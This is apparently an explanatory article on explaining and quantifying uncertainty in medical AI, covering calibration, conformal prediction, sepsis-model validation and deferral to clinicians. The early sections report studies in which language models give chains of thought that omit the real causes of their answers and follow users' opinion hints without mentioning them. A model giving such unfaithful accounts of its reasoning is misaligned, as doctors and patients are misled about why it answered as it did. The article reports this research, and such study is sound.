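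Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether a model's reasoning changes when the question does. They asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then changed "acute" to "chronic". The new chain of thought was still about the acute illness, and the answer stayed the same. Across 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits to severity, negation, age or sex changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

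That figure probably overstates the problem, because two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed. An explanation can reasonably leave out a change of age that doesn't matter, but it's harder to excuse one that discusses the acute illness when the question was about the chronic one. Xu and colleagues also damaged the chains of thought and had the models continue from them, and accuracy hardly changed. Most of these models were small, so the result may not apply to the larger ones that patients use.

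Matton and colleagues deleted one fact at a time from 30 MedQA questions, asked each question 50 times, and calculated how much the distribution of answers changed. They then counted how often the explanations cited that fact as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so it is high when the most influential facts are also the most often cited.

One question concerned the long-term care of a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted she was fat and refused food. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three of the facts came out as follows:

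| Fact | Effect on the answers (0 is none) | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor would probably find her vital signs and refusal of treatment relevant, so the doctor couldn't tell from the explanation that the most influential fact was missing. Over all 30 questions, the scores were 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the older GPT-3.5, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the models.

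### When an explanation leaves something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can omit a hint and still describe part of the real process. Any short account of a large calculation must omit details. In their main experiments with three small models, at least 80% of explanations failed the hint test. But when they replaced the failed chains of thought with three dots, the answer often changed (in up to 60% of cases in one setting), so the written reasoning had affected the answer in those cases.

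When Gemma 3 4B generated 16 explanations for a question with a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was nearly 90%. A mention rate of only one in eight would be enough to produce this result, since 1 − (7/8)^16 is 88%, and a patient who read a single explanation would then have just a one-in-eight chance of seeing the hint mentioned. For hints hidden in formatting or data tags, generating more explanations hardly raised the chance of a mention.

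*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a trustworthy explanation must include every critical cause of the answer. This standard is better for medical decisions, because an omitted cause can be the one that would have changed the doctor's mind. Zaman and Srivastava are still right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false.

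Hints are also artificial, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that Arcuschin and colleagues found invented justifications in answers to ordinary questions without hints, at rates that varied widely between models. The paper calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning.

### Why training can produce the gap

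A language model first learns to continue text that people wrote. That text contains many good explanations of why smoking leads to heart attacks, but no record of the calculations the model will later perform on a patient's notes. When someone asks for its reasons, the model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, and it is likely to give a standard medical explanation whether or not that matches its calculations.

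Later training can widen the gap between a model's explanation and its real reasons. If training rewards only correct final answers, a chain of thought that omits the real cause gets the same reward as one that includes it. People who rate answers can judge whether an explanation is convincing and sometimes whether it is correct, but they can't see the calculation behind it. They also tend to reward answers that agree with them. Mehta found that models followed hints about a user's opinion in 45.5% of cases, more often than other kinds of hints, but mentioned them in only 43.6%.

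The gap varies between models. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. Models from the same company differed considerably: DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, and the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. This suggests that training methods matter, although the study didn't vary them one at a time.

### Reports on internal states

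A faithful explanation would be easier to get if language models could report on their own internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by adding a pattern that represents a known concept to a model's activity, then asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials, the model described the concept. For example, when the pattern represented text in capital letters, the model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The paper warns that this is an unnatural situation, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use.

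A model might also infer the concept from strange words it has already written. To prevent this, *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then asked about it after the injection had stopped. The visible text was identical with and without the injection, yet the model's responses contained information about which concept had been injected.

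Other results are negative. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that they could detect in its internal activity. They could train the model to name the state without error, but without that training its reports hardly differed from those in control tests, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed. For instance, models' judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

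*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a model's report on its internal state as genuine only if the report is accurate, depends on that state, comes from a representation of that state, and is not inferred from the model's earlier output. Even a report that met these criteria would show only that a model can detect one strong, artificial signal. To explain a risk estimate, a model would have to identify which of many ordinary facts affected it and by how much, and none of these experiments tested that. Confidence that a model states in words also needs to be checked separately.

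### Calling a risk model

A language model can also call a dedicated risk model and relay the result. *RiskAgent* (2025) describes a system that does this with validated clinical tools. For the woman in the PREDICT example, a language model would read her notes, enter her age, blood pressure and other details into the equation, and report the result, 5.11%.

This mainly improves correctness. On a test of medical calculations, RiskAgent with GPT-4o got 67.71% of the answers right, well above GPT-4o alone. It scored 95% on drug doses, but only 61.67% on rule-based diagnosis. An exact equation can't correct a wrong input, so if the language model missed the diabetes in the woman's notes, PREDICT would return a risk that was too low. The language model also has to choose a suitable tool and recognise when the notes lack a value the tool needs.

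Using a tool makes the number more faithful, provided the system records the inputs and passes on the result unchanged, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The language model's explanation of the number may still be unfaithful. It could say that the woman's risk is high mainly because of her cholesterol, although in PREDICT her diabetes raises it much more. The software could avoid this by building the explanation directly from the terms of PREDICT's equation. Delphi-2M has no such terms, so the language model would be inventing reasons for another black box.

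Plausibility needs no help, since the explanations were already convincing. A validated tool's name could make a wrong one more so.

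## How can a model report its confidence?

A predicted risk of 20% indicates uncertainty about what will happen to a patient, but not how reliable that figure is. It could come from a model trained on 40,000 people or on 500. Researchers can check predicted risks against actual outcomes and correct the predictions. They can also report a range or a set of possible answers instead of a single one.

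### What a 20% risk means for one person

A risk describes a group of people. A 20% risk means that about 20 of every 100 people with the same recorded features develop the disease, but the model can't identify which 20. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a doctor might say that, of 100 people with the same characteristics as the patient, the model predicts 30 will die within five years and 70 will live.

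A person's predicted risk depends on which features the model has. In the earlier example of 2,000 people, a smoker who carries a lighter has a predicted risk of 5.5% from a model with no features, 8.2% from a model that uses only the lighter, and 10% from a model that uses only smoking. Each figure is the correct disease frequency for a group the person belongs to, and adding a blood test result might change the prediction again.

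In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) call this the *reference class problem* and conclude that truly individual risks don't exist. No model has every fact about a person, so defining their real risk as the one that takes every fact into account gives no way to choose between 8.2% and 10%, except to prefer the model with better information.

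### Chance, limited data and wrong models

Two people with identical features can have different outcomes even under the best possible model. Statisticians call this *aleatoric uncertainty*, from the Latin word for dice. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing what the best possible model is. Barreñada and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- **Estimation uncertainty:** another sample of patients would have produced slightly different parameters.
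- **Model uncertainty:** another researcher might have chosen different features or a different type of model.
- **Applicability uncertainty:** hospitals differ in their patients and in how they measure things.

They measured these on a real problem, estimating the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They used all 594 combinations of 33 ways of building a model, six ways of measuring the tumour or handling missing data, and three hospitals that supplied the training patients. They trained each combination on 100 random samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 women. The table gives the width of the middle 95% of the risk estimates for one woman, averaged over the 100 women. It also gives the share of models that classified her differently from the majority at a 10% risk threshold, which is common in this setting.

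| Training patients | Width, only the sample varied | Width, everything varied | Disagreed, only the sample varied | Disagreed, everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

More data nearly eliminated the estimation uncertainty but left most of the other uncertainty. The average AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row, so someone who looked only at how well the models ranked patients would have missed the disagreement.

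Some of the 59,400 models were so poor that a hospital that checked them would have rejected them, so the widths overstate the disagreement among good models. But every model used the same six features, and varying those would have increased the disagreement. The researchers also generated the larger training sets artificially from real patients' data.

Barreñada and colleagues still think such models are worth using, because a model can improve decisions across many patients even if its estimate for any one of them is uncertain. But two equally useful models may lead to opposite advice for the same woman, and she will normally see the result of only one.

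### Checking risks against outcomes

A model is calibrated if, for every predicted risk p,

P(disease | predicted risk = p) = p

Few people get exactly the same prediction, so researchers often group similar ones. Suppose a test on 1,000 people gives these results:

| Predicted risk | People | Developed the disease | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 10% |
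| 40% | 100 | 28 | 28% |

A *calibration plot* shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the low-risk group lies above it and the high-risk group below it, so the predictions are too extreme. The average predicted risk and the share of people who developed the disease are both 8.2%, so comparing only the averages would not reveal the problem.

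*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the plot in one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of people in each group:

ECE = Σ (people in group ÷ all people) × |observed risk − predicted risk|

In the example, the ECE is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.4 percentage points. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines ECE for a network's confidence in its chosen answer, but the same sum works for disease risks.

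ECE can hide serious errors. The 12-point error in the high-risk group adds only 1.2 points to the ECE because the group is small, although these are the people a doctor would probably treat. For a rare disease, a model that gives everyone a risk of 0.2% when the true figure is 0.1% would have an ECE of only 0.1 points, even though its estimates are twice as high as they should be.

A calibrated model can still be useless for telling high-risk people from low-risk people. If a model gave all 1,000 people in the table a risk of 8.2%, its single point would lie on the diagonal and its ECE would be zero, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it couldn't rank anyone above anyone else. The model in the table is less well calibrated, but it identifies 100 people whose risk is more than three times the average.

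A model can rank patients well but misestimate their risk, as the Pooled Cohort Equations did in New Zealand, and this can change who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British cardiovascular risk scores on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 compared with 0.771, but it overestimated risk. As a result, if treatment started at a ten-year risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

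*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting the AUC, a smooth calibration curve, the spread of predicted risks among people with and without the outcome, and a measure of whether the model leads to better decisions.

The curve is itself an estimate. Riley and colleagues show one for a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among patients with a predicted risk of 80%, the data were consistent with a true risk from 78% to 100%. For a predicted risk of 20%, the range was about 25% to 45%, so the model probably underestimated those patients' risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggestion that a precise curve needs at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it.

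### Correcting the probabilities

Researchers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the model. They take patients from outside the training data and fit a logistic regression that converts each predicted risk p into a corrected risk q:

ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) = α + β × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The *calibration slope*, β, is 1 if the spread of the risks is right. A slope below 1 means that the original risks were too extreme, and multiplying by the slope pulls them closer together. The *calibration intercept*, α, moves all the risks up or down. For the table above, the best fit has a slope of about 0.64 and an intercept of about −0.73. The correction changes 2% to 3.9%, 10% to 10.6% and 40% to 27.2%, all close to the observed risks.

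*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* interprets a negative intercept as a sign that a model overestimates risk overall. This interpretation is reliable only when the slope is close to 1. In the example, the average prediction is exactly right, but the intercept is −0.73 because it offsets the lower slope, which alone would have raised everyone's predicted risk. Fixing the slope at 1 before estimating the intercept avoids this problem, and would give an intercept of zero here.

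Slopes below 1 are common because of *overfitting*, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts blocked heart arteries, developed on 5,677 patients in Europe and America and tested on 4,888 in Innsbruck. In the Innsbruck test, it had a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04, so its predicted risks were both too extreme and too high. Subtracting 1.04 from the log-odds turns a risk of 60% into about 35%.

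A model usually overestimates risk when it is used in a place where the disease is rarer. In Innsbruck, however, the model overestimated risk even though the disease was more common than in the original data (44% of patients compared with 31%). A hospital therefore can't work out how to correct a model's estimates from disease rates alone and needs outcomes from its own patients.

Recalibration with a positive slope keeps people in the same order of risk, so the AUC doesn't change. It also can't distinguish between people who received the same score from the model.

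Many neural networks choose among several answers, such as possible diagnoses. They calculate a score z for each answer and convert the scores into probabilities. *Temperature scaling* divides every score by the same number T first:

probability of answer k = exp(zₖ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Suppose the scores for three diagnoses are 4, 2 and 1. With T = 1, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, they are 63%, 23% and 14%. The first diagnosis is still the most likely, so the network is right exactly as often as before, but its confidence is lower. Researchers choose T using cases kept out of training.

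Guo and colleagues found that this single number was often enough to correct the overconfidence of the image and text classifiers they tested. They suggest that the overconfidence came from training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce its training error further only by raising its confidence in those answers. The extra confidence carries over to new cases, where the network is right less often.

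### Delphi-2M's calibration by age

Shmatko and colleagues checked Delphi-2M's calibration separately for each sex and five-year age band. A model that overestimates the risk of a disease at age 50 and underestimates it at 75 could appear well calibrated in a check that combined the two ages.

For each disease and age band, they took the moment of diagnosis for everyone diagnosed in that band and a random moment in the band for every other participant. They used the last prediction before each moment, if it was less than a year old. They then grouped similar predictions and compared each group's predictions with its actual yearly rate of diagnoses. The groups ran from a yearly rate of one in a million up to 1, and each covered a range several times wider than the one below it. If they had used ten equal groups of 10 percentage points, all the predictions for most diseases would have fallen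 into the lowest group.

The predicted rates closely matched the observed number of cases, which is hard to achieve for a model that covers more than 1,000 diseases. The rates therefore estimate how often disease occurs, as well as ranking people by risk.

But the predictions match the diagnoses in UK Biobank's records. As the septicaemia example showed, predictions can match those records and still be far too low for people whose hospital diagnoses are missing from them. Shmatko and colleagues also warn that the model isn't reliable from age 80, because few participants have been followed to that age.

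### Ensembles and Bayesian models

Calibration is measured across groups of people. For each person, Delphi-2M gives a single rate per disease and does not indicate how strongly the data support it. An *ensemble*, a collection of models trained for the same task, can help indicate this. The spread of the models' predictions for one patient shows how much the answer depends on chance differences in training.

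One way to build an ensemble is *bootstrapping*. A computer draws 500 patients at random from a group of 500, allowing repeats, fits a model to the draw, and does this many times. Riley and colleagues did it 10,000 times for a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 500 patients, 35 of whom died. For one patient, the model's estimate was 24%, but the middle 95% of the bootstrap estimates ran from about 8% to 58%. The ranges were much narrower when they used 40,830 patients.

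Training a large neural network thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so researchers often train just a few copies from different random starting parameters. If all the copies use the same patient records, the spread of their predictions measures how much the starting parameters matter, but not how much the predictions would change with a different sample of patients.

A *Bayesian* model reaches a similar result by a different route. It begins with a range of plausible values for each parameter and gives more weight to values that fit the data:

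P(parameters | data) ∝ P(data | parameters) × P(parameters)

Each plausible set of parameters gives a risk for the patient, so the output is a distribution of risks. Riley and colleagues describe a Bayesian model by Fanconi and colleagues that estimates the risk that cancer patients will need emergency care after chemotherapy. It identified patients whose range of risks crossed the 20% threshold, and the researchers wanted more information about them before deciding. Its predictions were also less certain for Black patients than for other groups, which a single number per patient would have hidden.

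The spread can change the decision. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation gives a risk of 5.1%, but the average over the whole distribution of his possible risks is 4.7%, which would mean no biopsy.

Disagreement between models measures only part of the uncertainty. Suppose five models all give one patient a risk of 20%, while they give another patient 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%. Both patients have an average risk of 20%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome splits into two parts:

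p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Here p is one model's risk and p̄ is the average. The left side is 0.16 for both patients. The variance of p, which measures how much the models disagree, is zero for the first patient and 0.013 for the second. The remaining 0.147 for the second patient, or 92% of the total, is the models' estimate of the variance due to chance. More training data could bring the five models' predictions closer together, but the doctor would still not know whether this patient would fall ill.

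Agreement among the models is also weak evidence that they are right, because they may share a mistake. A thousand bootstrap copies of a pneumonia model would probably all have learned the asthma pattern, so the small spread in their predictions would not have revealed the mistake.

Riley and colleagues recommend that every risk model report the uncertainty of its predictions, but they don't recommend that doctors always share it with patients. A range around a probability is hard to explain, and its importance depends on the person. In their example, a man's estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with a range from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might see no reason for a biopsy even at 10%, while a healthy 40-year-old might want further tests because his risk could be that high.

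### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the true answer. In the most common version, *split conformal prediction*, researchers keep some cases out of training and use them to decide how large the sets must be.

Suppose they have 99 such cases and want the sets to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. For each case, they calculate an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. They sort the scores and take number

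(99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90

counting from the smallest, and use that score as the threshold. (If the calculation doesn't give a whole number, they round up.) For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If a patient's probabilities are 90% for pneumonia, 6% for heart failure and 4% for a blood clot in the lung, the set contains only pneumonia. If they are 45%, 35% and 20%, it contains all three, and the doctor can see that the model's prediction is uncertain.

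The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's error score for the true diagnosis among the other 99 scores. If the new patient is the same sort of case as the rest, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. Tied scores can only raise that chance.

The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but it requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases was equally likely, so nothing distinguishes the new one. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break this assumption. The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With only 99 cases, the coverage of one particular threshold can easily be 3 percentage points higher or lower.

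If a model is poor, its sets must be large to meet the guarantee. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two language models with about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice medical questions. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But at 90% coverage, the sets contained on average between 63% and 89% of the options, depending on the model and the language. With four options, even 63% is about two and a half, so the sets rule out little.

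Conformal sets are also a poor fit for yes-or-no predictions about the future. With the threshold above, a person with a 20% risk gets the set "disease or no disease", which is true but less informative than the 20% figure.

### When 90% coverage fails people

Suppose a hospital tests its prediction sets on 1,000 people. The sets contain the correct answer for 92% of the 900 people in one group and 72% of the 100 in another. That is 828 + 72 = 900 people, or 90% overall, so the guarantee holds. But the sets are wrong for 28% of the smaller group, almost three times the 10% that the target allows.

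The problem is worse for rare diseases. If 5% of people have a disease, a program that always answers "no disease" is right for 95% of people but misses every case. Split conformal prediction can do almost as badly. Suppose a model never gives anyone a disease risk above 30%. Healthy people then have error scores of at most 0.30, and people with the disease have scores of at least 0.70. About 94 of the 99 people used for calibration are healthy, so the 90th-lowest score, which sets the cutoff, is at most 0.30. A set could then include "disease" only if the model gave it a probability of at least 70%, which this model never does. The few people with the highest risks may get an empty set, which a poorly designed program could display as a clean result.

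Using separate thresholds fixes both problems. A *group-specific* version calculates one for each group, so the 100 people above would get larger sets, which would contain the true answer about 90% of the time. A *class-specific* version calculates one for each true answer. A person's set then includes "disease" if its score is no higher than the threshold from calibration cases who had the disease, so about 90% of people who are ill will have "disease" in their sets. If the model separates ill from healthy people badly, many healthy people will too.

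These versions need far more data. To find 99 people with a disease that affects 5%, researchers need about 1,980 people for calibration. A 90% target requires at least nine cases for each threshold, because with eight the formula calls for the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. A group of 100 people would include only about five with the disease, so the program would have to put "disease" in every set. Among the 100,639 people whom Shmatko and colleagues kept out of training, about ten would have a disease that affects one in 10,000, which is barely enough for one threshold and too few to divide by sex or age.

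Researchers also have to choose the groups. Each person belongs to many groups, and 90% coverage for women and for people over 70 doesn't ensure 90% coverage for women over 70. Guaranteeing coverage for every combination of features raises the reference class problem again, because most combinations contain hardly anyone. Van Calster and colleagues call the equivalent goal for calibration utopian.

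### Confidence from language models

A language model can state its confidence, for example "I am 90% sure this is appendicitis". This number is generated text, like the model's explanations, and may not match how often the model is right. Researchers compare stated confidence with two alternatives. In *repeated sampling*, they ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree, so eight "flu" answers out of ten give 80%. *Internal probabilities* are the probabilities the model calculates for each word or word fragment as it writes.

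According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for an answer, and internal probabilities become less reliable after companies train a model on people's ratings of its replies. Many companies also don't give users full access to these probabilities.

The confidence a model states is usually too high. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* cites earlier research in which models expressed high confidence whether or not they were right. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared methods in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using questions about medical images. Confidence estimated by repeated sampling was better calibrated overall than stated confidence. Rewording the request didn't reliably help, and asking the model to reason step by step made little or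 no difference.

Internal probabilities can be just as overconfident, but they are easier to correct. In the Arabic and English tests, their ECE was between 24 and 49 percentage points, and temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of it. The corrected probabilities still separated right from wrong answers only moderately well. Ranking answers by the gap between the two most probable options gave AUCs from 0.58 to 0.73. Much like the model that gave everyone the average risk, a model with an AUC of 0.58 can have confidence that matches its accuracy overall but is little help in judging any particular answer.

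Stated confidence did better in the most detailed comparison, *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 27 methods on 583 medical cases with two models, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1. The models received each case in six stages, from a single sentence to the full record, and gave a diagnosis at each stage. Stated confidence was best at separating right from wrong diagnoses on two of the three collections of cases. On the third, which came from medical licensing exams, it did poorly and repeated sampling was best.

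Ren and colleagues also report correlations of 0.98 or more between GPT-4.1's stated confidence and its accuracy. These correlations appear to compare average confidence with average accuracy at only the six stages, so they show that confidence rose as the model received more information. A model whose confidence rose from 90% to 95% while its accuracy rose from 10% to 60% could have the same correlation and still be badly overconfident.

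Their examples show how the alternatives can overstate a model's confidence. Llama-3.1 wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of poisoning, which it writes in five fragments. It gave the first, "Ant", a low probability, but the rest were then almost certain to follow, so the average was 75%. With repeated sampling, a model told only that a patient has a fever may answer "flu" every time because flu is common in its training data, although the patient could equally have a cold or pneumonia.

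The fever example also shows that a diagnosis can be reasonable even when there is too little information to support it. Ren and colleagues built MedConf for such cases. It looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed disease, then has the language model mark each one as present, missing or contradicted by what the patient said. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gave appendicitis a confidence of 30 out of 100 because several decisive symptoms were missing.

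MedConf's developers report that it did better than the existing methods in all their tests. With Llama-3.1 on one dataset, its AUC for separating right from wrong diagnoses was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods, though some of those were very weak. Nobody else appears to have repeated the comparison, and the strongest model tested, GPT-4.1, is no longer among the leading ones. MedConf's list of missing symptoms may be more useful than its score, since a doctor can check the list and use it to decide what to ask next.

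## How can a model recognise and state its limits?

MedConf lists the symptoms missing from a patient's case. A model can also make a wrong prediction with high confidence when nothing is missing, because the patient is unlike anyone in its training data.

Suppose a network classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia or heart failure. Its two probabilities must add up to 100%, so it can't label an X-ray of a collapsed lung as neither. If the image shares a pattern with the pneumonia images, the network may give pneumonia a probability of 97%. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because researchers check the probabilities on patients who have one of the two diseases.

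Numbers outside the training range cause similar problems. Suppose a model calculates the log-odds of disease from one blood test as 0.1 × (result − 50). A result of 80, the highest in the training data, gives a risk of 95%. A result of 120 gives 99.9%, so the model is most confident where it had no training data. The true risk might level off or fall above 80, or someone might have typed 120 instead of 12. Neural networks also often extend their predictions in straight lines.

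Both are cases of distribution shift, which can also affect a whole hospital at once.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

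In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis that the model identified, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics.

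Some of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the remaining patients were sicker. That explains why a larger share of patients triggered alerts, but not why the total rose. The study didn't measure accuracy, so some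 of the extra alerts may have been correct. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about their number.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built from many decision trees, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. In August 2025 Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table gives the range of results across the four systems when the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

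| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Alerted patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. The threshold score for catching 60% of cases ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold.

Researchers usually judge a sepsis prediction model by each patient's highest score, which can hide false alarms. A patient who triggers a false alert on Monday and a correct one on Thursday counts as a success. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also checked predictions hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC for the model's second version fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for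 each true one rose from 6 to 24. When they simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without local retraining, which may have lowered its score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* and got an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions over eight hours. Their AUC per visit ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used. An AUC for this model therefore means little unless it is reported with the sepsis definition, the time window and the hospital.

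### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A program can check each record before the risk model uses it. One check measures the record's distance from the average training record, allowing for features that vary together. Let a and b be a person's weight and waist measurement, each in standard deviations above the average, and let r be the correlation between them. The *Mahalanobis distance* D is then

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

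Suppose the correlation r between weight and waist size is 0.8. Someone 2 standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the average. Someone 2 above on weight and 2 below on waist size has a distance of 6.3, although neither measurement is extreme. A program that checked one feature at a time would treat these two people alike. For images, researchers often apply the formula to a network's internal activity, because distances between pixel values mean little.

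Another check estimates *density*, which is how probable a record is under a model of the training data. This check can be badly misleading when records have many features. Suppose a record lists 100 unrelated conditions, each present in 10% of people. The average person has ten, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But an empty record is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular record with ten conditions. If a fault in a hospital's data connection produces blank records, a density check will rate them as the most normal of all.

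Disagreement within an ensemble can also show that a patient is unlike those in the training data. Five models trained on people aged 40 to 70 might estimate a 55-year-old's risk at between 9% and 11%, but a 90-year-old's at anything from 15% to 60%, because they had no training data at that age. If all five extend the same straight line, however, they will also agree at 90, and the ensemble will not reveal that the patient is unfamiliar.

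None of these methods detects a change in the relation between the inputs and the disease. Suppose doctors start giving people with an irregular heartbeat a new drug that halves their risk of stroke, and the model has no input for the drug. The patients' records look the same as before, so their distance and density are normal. Every model in the ensemble still gives a risk of 20%, although the true risk is now 10%. Researchers can find this error only by comparing the predicted risks with the patients' outcomes.

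Detectors also raise false alarms. If one flags the most unusual 1% of ordinary patients, a clinic with 1,000 ordinary patients and five unfamiliar ones will get about ten false warnings and at most five correct ones.

### Passing cases to a doctor

*Abstention* means that a model makes no prediction for a case, usually so that a person decides. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 60 of them in the 200 cases where it is least certain. If it passes those 200 to clinicians, it makes 40 errors in the remaining 800, so its error rate falls from 10% to 5%.

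Passing on 200 cases at random would remove only about 20 errors and leave the rate at 10%, so the improvement depends on how well the model's confidence identifies its mistakes. It also says nothing about what happens to the 200 patients. These are the hardest cases, in which the model would have been wrong 30% of the time, and clinicians may find them hard too:

| Clinicians' error rate on the 200 cases | Clinicians' errors | Errors in all 1,000 cases |
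|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 60 |
| 30% | 60 | 100 |
| 40% | 80 | 120 |

In the last row, abstention halves the model's error rate but leaves patients worse off overall.

A system that *learns to defer* takes the doctor's accuracy into account. It passes on a case when

P(doctor is right | case) > P(model is right | case)

The model defers to the doctor when the doctor is more likely to be right. For example, it defers if it has a 70% chance of being right and the doctor has an 85% chance, but it answers, despite its low confidence, if its chance is 60% and the doctor's is 50%. To learn this rule, the system needs past cases with the model's score, the doctor's opinion and the correct answer.

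Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described such a system, CoDoC, in 2023. They tested it on past mammograms from British breast screening, where two doctors read each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. These are calculations from old scans, so they don't show how doctors would behave if they knew the system had passed them a case because it was difficult.

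### Medical questions without an answer

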